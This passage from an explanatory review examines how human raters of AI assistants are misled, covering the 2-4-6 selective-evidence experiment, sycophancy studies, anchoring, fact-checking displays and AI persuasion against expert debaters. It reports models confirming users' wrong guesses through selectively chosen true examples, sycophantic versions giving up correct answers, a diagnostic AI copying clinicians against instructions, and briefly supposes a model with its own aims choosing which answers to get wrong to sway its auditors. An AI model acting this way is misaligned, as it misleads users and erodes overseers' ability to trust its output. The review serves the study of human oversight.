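The expression in square brackets is Bayes' rule. Its denominator, Z(d), is the total probability the person gave to seeing d, which is the sum of p(d | h′) p(h′ | d₀) over every hypothesis h′. The second sum is how often the assistant actually shows d, across every guess the person might have named.

These two quantities are the same. Both add up the probability of d under each hypothesis, weighted by how strongly the person believes that hypothesis. Only the letters differ. They cancel, which leaves

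Σ_d p(d | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀).

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to 1. So the average belief is the same after the exchange as before it, and the same argument applies to every later exchange. The calculation doesn't depend on the truth, so the conversation can't bring people any closer to it.

Individual people's beliefs do change, however. Each person sees examples typical of their own guess, so by the same reasoning as for the honest assistant, their belief concentrates on the hypothesis that best predicts those examples, which is the guess itself.

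Suppose 100 raters are checking a long report, which is either careful, with 80% of its passages sound, or careless, with 20% sound. Each rater is 70% sure it is careful. Seventy of them tell the assistant it looks careful, thirty say it looks careless, and each asks to see a passage. The assistant shows a sound passage to those who said careful and an unsound one to those who said careless.

| Rater's guess | Belief that the report is careful, before | After one passage, on average |
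|---|---|---|
| Careful (70 raters) | 70% | 80% |
| Careless (30 raters) | 70% | 48% |
| All 100 | 70% | 70% |

After many passages, 70 of the 100 raters will be nearly certain that the report is careful and the other 30 nearly certain that it is careless, regardless of which is true. If the assistant had picked passages at random, all 100 would have reached the right answer.

The average stayed the same because the raters named guesses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 had named the likelier hypothesis, as many people would, the average belief that the report is careful would have risen from 70% to 80%. The group would then drift toward the hypothesis it first thought likelier.

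The harm comes entirely from the rater's mistake about how the assistant chose the evidence. A rater who knew that the passages were picked to match the guess would learn nothing from them and would not change their view. People in this analysis weigh the evidence correctly and still become falsely certain, unlike those in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, who weighed evidence badly by reading too much into a fruitless web search.

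### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule that produced them. Many guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and then check sequences such as 8-10-12, which fit that guess but also fit many broader rules. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers were even.

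The researchers recruited 557 people online and randomly assigned them to five versions of GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, people saw a sequence, typed their guess about the rule, and said how likely it was to be correct. The model supplied the second and third sequences. One version was told to pick sequences that fit the person's guess, another was told to pick sequences that didn't, and a third took them from a fixed list of random even numbers. An "agreeable" version was told to make people feel clever, but not which numbers to show. The default version had no special instructions about numbers or manner.

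| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Agreeable model | 11.8% | not reported |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default model | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default model became more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. The model had not been told to confirm their guesses, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the version that had. It could produce this effect without saying anything false, because the sequence 8-10-12 does fit the rule. This is selective disclosure, in which what the assistant leaves out depends on the person's guess.

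Some of the comparisons are weaker than the table suggests. As the researchers predicted, people did better with sequences that broke their guess (14.1%) than with sequences that fitted it (8.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The difference between 14.1% and the default model's 5.9% was significant only in a one-sided test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.043). The gap between the default model and random sequences was much larger and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers had not listed that comparison among their main predictions.

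More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the model confirmed. Those who left may have been stuck, which would make the random group look more successful than it was. But this can't account for the main result. Even if a fifth of the random group had dropped out before giving a final guess, and all of them would have failed, about 24% would still have found the rule. The confidence figures are less reliable, because people who were losing confidence may have been the most likely to quit.

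Sequences that broke the guess probably helped less than random numbers because they could still fit a similar wrong guess. The researchers' example of a sequence that breaks "goes up by two" is 2-8-14. Someone who sees it can move to "goes up by equal steps" and still be wrong. Random numbers can go down, repeat or change by uneven amounts, so they rule out many narrow guesses at once.

The puzzle took about five minutes, and nobody had any stake in the answer. People also had to state a guess in every round, which raters can avoid. But raters who state a guess are in much the same position, and they have fewer chances to discover a mistake than someone who eventually learns the rule.

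### Why raters may prefer an agreeable assistant

People mostly seem to trust an assistant more when it agrees too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports three experiments with 2,405 people on conflicts in their personal lives. After a single exchange with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were in the right, and they trusted and preferred that model. A friendlier tone was not the reason. According to Fortune (2026), Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that a more neutral delivery of the same content made no difference.

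Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied more ordinary tasks. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the default model. All four scored between 53% and 54% on neutral exam questions. They then had a simulated user repeatedly argue for wrong answers to a different set of questions. The objective version finished with 81.9% correct, the default model with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%.

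In one of their two user studies, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. They gave these average ratings out of five:

| Rating | Objective version | Highest of the comparisons reported |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful | 3.66 | 4.47 (strongly sycophantic) |
| Satisfying | 3.76 | 4.41 (ordinary model) |
| Trustworthy | 3.73 | 4.26 (ordinary model) |

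People put less trust in the version that held on to correct answers than in the ordinary model, which often gave them up. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary model, which was already agreeable. On one set of questions, the ordinary model sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, while a neutral model would have done so half the time.

The ratings had little to do with how useful the assistants were. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four. In the other study, where 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, the final emails were equally good. But the objective version seemed to lower people's confidence more often than the ordinary model did (in 13.9% of discussions versus 3.6%), though the test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

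Naveed and Fain did not separate agreement from tone, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The discussions had no correct answers, and nobody had to choose between a pleasant assistant and a correct one. A rater who is paid for accuracy might choose differently. Still, if a developer gives raters the assistant they say they like, it could easily be one that agrees with them too much.

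An AI that disagrees with people can lose their trust, even when the alternative is agreement without flattery. In the four scenario-based experiments of *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment*, people trusted an AI less when its advice conflicted with their own judgment, and the drop was larger when it gave no reasons. The experiments didn't establish which advice was correct, so some of the distrust may have been sensible.

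An earlier experiment with robots, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured people's confidence as they identified threats. Those who kept their first answer became about 16 points more confident if the robot agreed and about 8 points less confident if it disagreed. The second figure leaves out everyone whom the disagreement persuaded to switch, so the two figures don't show that agreement has twice the effect.

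People don't always dismiss an AI that disagrees with them, either. Tomaino's participants, described earlier, yielded more when they thought their opponent was an AI than when they thought it was a human. But the disagreements were about matters of taste, where people may not mind giving way.

### Neutral wording, counterexamples and fresh conversations

Neutral wording has the most direct support. Dubois and colleagues found that turning a user's statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. An interface for raters could rephrase statements this way automatically. But the study measured the model's replies, not whether people who read them reached better verdicts.

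No single wording is perfectly neutral. In Parikh's tests, rewording the neutral question moved the share of "yes" replies from 31% to 71%. Parikh therefore repeated every item in three wordings to see which results held in all of them. A rater can at least check for a habit of saying "yes" by asking in one conversation whether a claim is accurate and in another whether it is inaccurate. If the assistant says "yes" both times, the rater has no reason to believe either answer. This check would not expose an assistant that is consistently wrong.

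Asking for counterexamples should help when the assistant has been picking evidence to fit a guess. In the closest test, the 2-4-6 experiment, people discovered the rule somewhat more often when they saw sequences that broke their guesses than when they saw the default model's. But the researchers gave the instruction to break the guesses, and every sequence had to fit the true rule. "What is wrong with this claim?" is another leading question, and an agreeable assistant may invent a fault, so the rater needs to check the counterexample as carefully as the original claim.

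The better result for random sequences also suggests taking the choice of evidence away from the assistant. A rater checking a long report can pick passages by random number and have the assistant examine each one. Nobody in these studies tried this with raters, but it removes the step that caused the problem in Batista and Griffiths' analysis.

A fresh conversation removes opinions that the rater has let slip, as long as the rater doesn't repeat them. It doesn't correct errors that the model would have made anyway. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, had repeated when asked a second time. A fresh chat corrected none of them, and asking several more times corrected two. When the user named the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing.

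A rater who doesn't know the answer may suggest a wrong one, and naming a plausible wrong answer turned many of the model's correct answers into errors. Telling the model it was wrong without offering another answer made its correct answers less stable and rarely fixed its wrong ones. A rater with doubts should therefore avoid naming the answer they expect.

Outside evidence worked better. When Tran gave models one retrieved sentence that contained the correct answer, they fixed 67% to 76% of their persistent errors. When the sentence didn't contain the answer, they fixed at most 16% and sometimes abandoned correct answers. If a fresh conversation produces the same doubtful claim again, a rater will usually make more progress by finding a relevant source and showing it to the assistant than by stating their own opinion.

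## Whether raters can tell a confident error from a correct answer

Neutral questions keep the rater's opinion out of the assistant's answer, but they don't correct errors the assistant has learned. These errors usually read as smoothly as correct answers, so the rater needs another way to tell them apart.

How well an answer is written is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2024), Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues collected answers to 300 questions about climate change from seven models available in 2023. Raters with a relevant education scored each answer's presentation (style and clarity, for example) separately from its content (such as accuracy and completeness). Nearly all the models wrote clearly and in correct language, but all scored lower on content. ChatGPT-3.5 came first for style, clarity and correct language, but no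 higher than fourth on any measure of content. When the researchers later added the scoring criteria to GPT-4's instructions, its average accuracy score rose from 3.77 to 3.92, but its average clarity score fell from 4.34 to 4.24.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but Wen and others found that training on human approval can make the remaining ones more convincing. People also seem to use the wrong cues to judge accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, although a citation helps a rater catch an error only if the rater opens it.

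A model's own confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence each time. The ratings were distributed much the same way for right and wrong answers. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, neither the ratings nor the agreement among the 20 answers helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time, which is what chance would produce.

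### Anchoring and reasonable updating

A rater who can't check an answer should still move some way toward it if the assistant is usually right. Anchoring is the further movement that comes from having seen the answer first. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, offer a formula that helps to separate the two. For a claim that is either true or false, a rational rater's final odds are

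prior odds × likelihood ratio of the rater's own evidence × likelihood ratio of the AI's answer.

To describe a biased rater, they raise each of the three terms to a power:

(prior odds)^γ × (own evidence)^α × (AI's answer)^β.

If all three powers are 1, the rater follows Bayes' rule. If β is greater than 1, the rater gives too much weight to the AI's answer, which is how Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring. If γ is greater than 1, the rater gives too much weight to an earlier opinion, which is confirmation bias.

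Suppose a rater starts at even odds and finds evidence that counts 4 to 1 against a claim. An assistant that is right 75% of the time then calls the claim true, which counts 3 to 1 in its favour. The rational odds are 3 to 4, or a 43% chance that the claim is true, so the rater should still reject it. With β = 2, the rater treats the one answer as if two independent assistants had given it. The odds become 9 to 4, or a 69% chance, and the rater accepts the claim.

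A rational rater should reach the same verdict whether the assistant's answer comes before or after the other evidence, just as multiplying three numbers gives the same result in any order. Researchers can test this by showing all raters the same material but having only half commit to a verdict before seeing the answer. If the raters who saw the answer before giving a verdict end up closer to it, they were influenced by when it appeared as well as by its value as evidence.

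People do fail a test of this kind when no AI is involved. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 289 people estimated eight quantities after reading background information, and saw an anchoring number either before or after the background. The anchor influenced estimates more when people saw it before the background. On average, the gap between estimate and anchor was 51% of the gap between the true value and the anchor when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came last.

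Anchoring is much harder to detect from how often people agree with an AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a record of accepted and rejected answers doesn't show whether people relied on the AI or already thought the same.

Rastogi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by planting errors. They trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. The participants then made 36 predictions while they could see the AI's prediction. The researchers had reversed the AI's prediction in eight cases that it had got right. People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. They disagreed with the unaltered predictions only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

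The researchers interpret this as people adjusting away from an anchor when they have time. But someone with 10 seconds to read ten facts also has less evidence of their own, so it is reasonable for them to rely more on the AI. The researchers also told everyone the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of the predictions they showed were correct. A person who believed the 85% figure should have put the odds that each prediction was correct at 5.7 to 1, when they were actually 1.4 to 1. Some of the agreement that looks like anchoring could therefore be sensible reasoning from false information.

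Extra time also has a drawback. In a second experiment, the same team gave people 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. People who also knew the AI's confidence got better at rejecting the errors it was unsure about, but overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time.

### Committing to a verdict first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested commitment directly in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient had the most carbohydrate and what should replace it. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, suggested replacements, and explained each one with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. In a quarter of the cases, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing another. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could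 have spotted the omission.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a note of how confident the AI was. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They either committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Found the ingredient with the most carbohydrate | AI wrong | All cases | AI right (implied) |
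|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% | 40% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% | 72% |
| Designs meant to make people think first | 27% | 57% | 67% |

When people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, they missed nearly all of its errors, including many they would have avoided alone. When the design made them think first, they recovered less than half of the lost accuracy on those cases. These designs also seem to have lowered accuracy by about five points where the AI was right, which is why overall accuracy barely changed.

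The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that commitment was what helped. A delay or a button may work as well as a written verdict. All three give people a reason to look at the photograph before the AI tells them what is in it. People also tended to trust and like a design less when it helped them catch more errors, so developers who go by raters' preferences would probably drop these designs.

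A recent trial found no clear advantage in showing clinicians a language model's assessment before they made their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, studied 70 clinicians as they diagnosed written cases. Some saw the AI's assessment before making their own and others saw it afterwards. In both arrangements, the AI also summarized where the two assessments agreed and disagreed. According to an earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, which was not a significant difference. They scored 75% with only their usual resources.

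However, when the clinician went first, the AI tended to copy the clinician's diagnoses, although the researchers had instructed it to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a check of 58 cases made after the trial. The AI's diagnoses fully overlapped with the clinician's three initial ones in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. Clinicians who committed first therefore got a less independent second opinion, which could have hidden a benefit of committing first. Average scores also don't show how many of the AI's errors each group caught.

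Having raters decide on an answer before they talk with the AI isn't enough to protect them from its errors. In the GPT-3.5 experiment by Recchia and colleagues and the loan experiment by He and colleagues, everyone decided alone first, and many still accepted the AI's errors. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped this step, so deciding first may have helped somewhat.

### Evidence without a verdict

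Raters may do better if they see the evidence an assistant found but not its conclusion. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters trained in fact-checking had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, which the team trained to work in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims and searched the web for evidence for and against each one. It then picked out useful quotations, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. Software made sure the quotations matched the search results word for word. The team ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed with it.

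Overall, the checker was 87.7% accurate, compared with 75.1% for unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people beat it by almost 11 points. Accepting the checker's verdict on the other sentences and sending these 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then looked for the best way to help people with the difficult sentences. They set up ten groups averaging 72 people. One group had no assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the checker's output. The table gives results for the 280 sentences. The 45% was calculated from the other figures in its row.

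| What raters saw | All 280 | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results and quotations were the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the checker was right, but left raters far less accurate than those with no assistance when it was wrong. The team had warned raters in several places that the output could be misleading. In a further test that offered a bonus for accuracy, raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

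Quotations may help a rater even when the checker's conclusion is wrong, because the mistake may be in how the checker interpreted them. A rater who sees only the quotations can still interpret them correctly, while one who also sees the checker's reasoning has to notice the mistake and then reject a complete argument.

Telling raters how confident the checker was didn't solve the problem. On these sentences, the confidence figure was fairly accurate and never above about 60%, and the instructions explained what it meant. Yet when the checker was wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence, without the evidence, did significantly worse than unaided raters. People who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse. But the experiment doesn't show that a verdict alone is safe, because the largest drop that missed significance was almost the same size as the drop with confidence shown.

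The better display also depends on how often the assistant is right. If people responded to each display as they did here, showing reasoning and verdicts would give higher overall accuracy than showing quotations alone once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than quotations on sentences where the checker was more confident. A team that cares only about overall accuracy might then choose to show verdicts, even though raters would catch fewer errors.

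These results come from sentences on which the checker had low confidence, but raters could see that only when the team displayed the confidence figure. In the other displays, wrong verdicts looked as confident as right ones. An error the model makes consistently could be harder to catch, because all the evidence it selects may support the wrong verdict.

The reported percentages imply that the checker made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above 62%. A system that sends people only the low-confidence sentences leaves out more than half of the checker's mistakes.

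### Two cases at once, and convincing explanations

One of the nine assisted groups saw a simple form of debate. These raters read two full outputs from the checker, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. There were no rebuttals, and raters could not ask questions. Their accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from that of unaided raters but well below that of raters who saw quotations.

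The two outputs did not mislead raters when the checker's preferred verdict was wrong, but they didn't help when it was right either. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the outputs. The display had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the team had not trained the checker to argue for both sides. This was a weak version of debate, so it provides little evidence about how a well-trained opponent that can answer the other side would affect raters.

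Jain and colleagues compare their findings with a 2023 experiment by Si and others, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. In that experiment, a model's help stopped being useful when it argued convincingly for something false. Showing people retrieved passages instead avoided over-reliance. Contrasting explanations also reduced it, but people then trusted the model too little when it was right. The debate display in the later experiment had much the same drawback.

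*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two kinds. Some encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the AI through explanations or statements of confidence. The results from Jain and colleagues favour the first kind, at least for people with little experience of the task.

### Why the benefit disappeared

The advantage of quotations did not last. Jain and colleagues later ran a third round with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice checking facts. Unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult ones, it rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above the earlier raters' accuracy with the quotations.

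Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The simplest explanation is that practised raters had learned to find and judge evidence themselves, so the checker's searches saved them little work, while its conclusions could still mislead them. The team didn't follow a fixed group of raters over time, so the better raters may also have been the ones who kept coming back.

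Practice may also explain part of the team's best overall result. The team used the checker's verdicts where it was confident and, for the other sentences, the majority vote of people who saw quotations. This combination scored 91.3%, two points higher than the same combination with unaided people, but the assisted raters included people from the earlier rounds. When the team repeated the comparison with practised raters in both groups, the combination scored 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without.

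An assistant that helps new raters may therefore need replacing after a few months. The team would have to keep some raters unassisted to find out when.

### When assistance includes the answer

Some assistants show candidate answers instead of one verdict. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers improved significantly where the model's own answer was right (by 17.4 points), but not where it was wrong (by 5.3 points).

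The researchers call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition, because people did no worse with the suggestions than without them. One gain was significant and the other wasn't, but this doesn't prove that they differ. The result does show that most of the benefit came from people adopting correct suggestions, and there is little sign that they got better at overriding the model.

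People also anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. A rater shown two candidate answers therefore doesn't weigh them equally. An interface could shuffle the answers, as Shi and colleagues did with three, but this would only make right and wrong suggestions equally likely to benefit from coming first. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on tedious tasks, where people used them to avoid checking. Suggestions helped when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text.

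Another assistant that gave verdicts did well, perhaps because its verdicts were easy to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in which the creditor asks to win because the debtor never responded. A court still has to check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that judged whether each of seven requirements was met, explained why, and linked each quotation to the highlighted passage in the court file.

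Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and were randomly assigned to review 12 cases each, with or without an AI assistant. Students who had the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but did slightly worse on those items than students working alone, so they still relied on it too much in some cases.

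This display showed quotations, reasoning and verdicts, the same kinds of information that misled raters at Google DeepMind. But the tasks were very different. A case file averages about 55 pages, and a student can check a quoted payment date against the original in seconds, while a claim about the world may have no single page that settles it. The court assistant was also right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so there were fewer errors to mislead the students.

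Averaged over the seven requirements, the students scored about 88% alone and 94% with the assistant, while the assistant scored 93% by itself. The assisted students' small advantage over the assistant was not statistically significant. They may have corrected some of its errors, but most of their improvement could have come from following a good assistant.

Linked quotations help most when the answer is on the page they lead to, and less when the problem is a missing document or a contradiction elsewhere in the file. Six of the reviewed cases failed to show properly who had owned the debt, which students could establish only by piecing several documents together. Students caught three of the six with the assistant and three without it. Six cases are too few to support a conclusion, but selective quotation would probably do the most harm in cases like these.

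An assistant can also help raters by pointing out faults. In the climate study, Bulian and colleagues had GPT-4 write a critique of each answer, quoting Wikipedia where it disagreed with the content. To test the critiques, the researchers wrote 30 examples, each with one deliberate flaw. At least two of three raters found the flaw in 77% of the examples with the critique and 60% without it.

The difference, 23 examples against 18, could easily be due to chance. All 30 examples contained a flaw, so a rater who complained about everything would have had a perfect score. The test therefore doesn't show whether the critiques led people to see flaws that weren't there. Raters reported more problems in GPT-4's real answers when they had critiques, but without an answer key nobody could tell how many of those problems were genuine. Bulian and colleagues warn that a model may point to a false problem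 and convince the rater of it.

When working without critiques, raters who had used them in earlier studies found more problems than people who had never seen any, but fewer than raters who were shown critiques. The experienced raters may have learned what to look for, which would fit the improvement with practice at Google DeepMind, or they may have become harsher.

### From fixed assistance to conversation

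Most of these experiments gave people fixed material, such as a prediction, a page of quotations or a written critique. Applying the results to an assistant that answers questions requires inference, and some of the inferences are safer than others.

The harm from combining reasoning with verdicts should carry over to conversation, because an ordinary chat reply contains both and a rater who doubts the verdict can ask for more reasoning. The first answer's influence should carry over too, since the rater reads the rest of the conversation with that answer in mind. It is unclear how long that influence would last, because none of the experiments on order followed people through a long exchange.

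Quotations should also help in a conversation if software checks their wording and the rater can open the source. Without the software check, a model can invent a quotation or change an important word.

Evidence without a verdict is less certain to remain harmless in a conversation. The DeepMind checker looked for evidence on both sides, and raters had no influence over its searches. When a rater questions an assistant, the evidence depends on what the rater asks for, and the 2-4-6 experiment showed how an assistant can confirm a wrong guess using only true examples. Verdicts are also hard to keep out of a conversation, because a rater who asks "Does this passage support the claim?" is asking for one.

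### What to show raters, and when

The evidence favours a sequence in which the assistant's conclusions come late:

1. The rater sees the item and any source material, then records a verdict and a probability. The interface keeps these from the assistant, so that it can't copy them.
2. The rater sees quotations for and against the claim, with links but no reasoning or verdict, and can revise the probability.
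3. The rater questions the assistant, starting with facts and definitions.
4. The assistant's verdict and reasoning come last, if at all, and the rater records a final probability.

The second step has the best support, though only for raters who are new to the task. The first has weaker support because nobody has shown that commitment works better than a simple delay. But it also lets researchers use the probability recorded at each step to see where raters abandoned a correct verdict, and whether a quotation or the assistant's own conclusion came just before they did.

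When the rater can check an answer almost instantly, as in the court files, it may be better to show the verdict early with a link to the relevant passage, because the extra steps would take time and add little. When checking is slow, the rater is more likely to accept an early verdict without checking it.

No experiment has tested the whole sequence. A team could test it by mixing in items with known answers, including some the assistant gets wrong while sounding sure, and comparing its raters with others who see the verdict first. The team would need to repeat the test as the raters gained experience and whenever it changed the model.

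## Whether the risk grows as models become more persuasive

A new model can change how raters perform by making fewer errors and by arguing for its remaining errors more convincingly. The worry is that models' persuasive skill will rise faster than raters' ability to check their answers. Errors would then become rarer but harder to reject, and a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement.

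The risk will grow only if models keep getting more persuasive and their added skill works about as well for false answers as for true ones. Raters must also respond to that skill at work the way participants in experiments do.

### Higher accuracy with fewer errors caught

Suppose a rater checks 100 claims. The rater's own checking turns up strong evidence for the correct verdict on 30%, weak evidence for the correct verdict on 40%, and weak evidence for the wrong verdict on 30%. These shares are the same whether the assistant is right or wrong.

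An unpersuasive assistant doesn't change the rater's mind, so the rater is right 70% of the time. A persuasive assistant can overcome weak evidence but not strong evidence, so the rater accepts all of the assistant's right answers and rejects only the 30% of its wrong answers that strong evidence contradicts.

| Per 100 claims | Unpersuasive, right on 75 | Persuasive, right on 75 | Persuasive, right on 95 |
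|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| Share of the assistant's errors rejected | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors accepted | 7.5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |

Persuasiveness alone raises the rater's accuracy by 12.5 points, although the rater accepts more than twice as many of the assistant's errors. If the assistant also becomes more accurate, the rater gets 96.5% right but catches less than half the share of errors they caught before, even though their own checking is no worse.

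The last column also shows a limit to the argument. The rater accepted 7.5 errors at the start, so an assistant that makes fewer than 7.5 errors per 100 claims can't raise the total above that, however persuasive it is. If all errors did equal harm, a persuasive and very accurate assistant would still be an improvement.

But the remaining errors may be the harmful ones, and training that rewards approval can reinforce any errors raters miss. A model with aims of its own could also choose which answers to get wrong, so a low average error rate would be little reassurance. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, whose experiments come next, list this among the dangers of persuasive AI because such a model could influence the people who audit it.

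### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI and skilled human persuaders. It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers told the AI models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to persuade by providing information.

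The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's views, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
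| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters' lead is measured against the AI in the same experiment, and was 6.0 points before coaching. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their own improvement of about one point was not statistically significant.

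The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, it did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

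Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

That correlation is more relevant to raters than the debaters' defeat, but these participants had agreed to discuss a policy and were not looking for errors or paid to catch false statistics.

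The tie at human speed doesn't prove that the number of claims was the cause, because the limits also shortened the replies and gave people more time to think. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, an instruction to be brief cut the AI's output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 and its claims by about a third. This did not detectably weaken the AI's effect, but telling it to argue without evidence did.

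The two results can both be right if each extra claim adds less than the one before. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points in the policy experiments. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, cutting claims by a third would cost only about

4.2 × ln(1.5) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.5 points.

Comparisons in *Just the Facts* had margins of about four points, so an effect that small could easily go unnoticed. A modest limit on reply length may therefore do little to protect a rater, while a severe one would also remove much of the assistant's useful information.

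### Size, training and accuracy

Those experiments show that models are already persuasive, but not how quickly they are becoming more so. The best evidence on that comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports earlier experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, run between December 2024 and May 2025.

They first compared a conversation with a fixed 200-word message. Conversation moved people 2.94 points more than the message with GPT-4o and 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5, increases of 41% and 52%. This is the strongest evidence that an assistant influences people more in conversation than through static text, though the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes and so contained much more material than the message.

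Larger models were more persuasive: a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a rise of 1.59 points. But among models whose developers had done the final training, size had no reliable effect (0.32 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5). Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.50 points, which is more than the 3.19 points the researchers' formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

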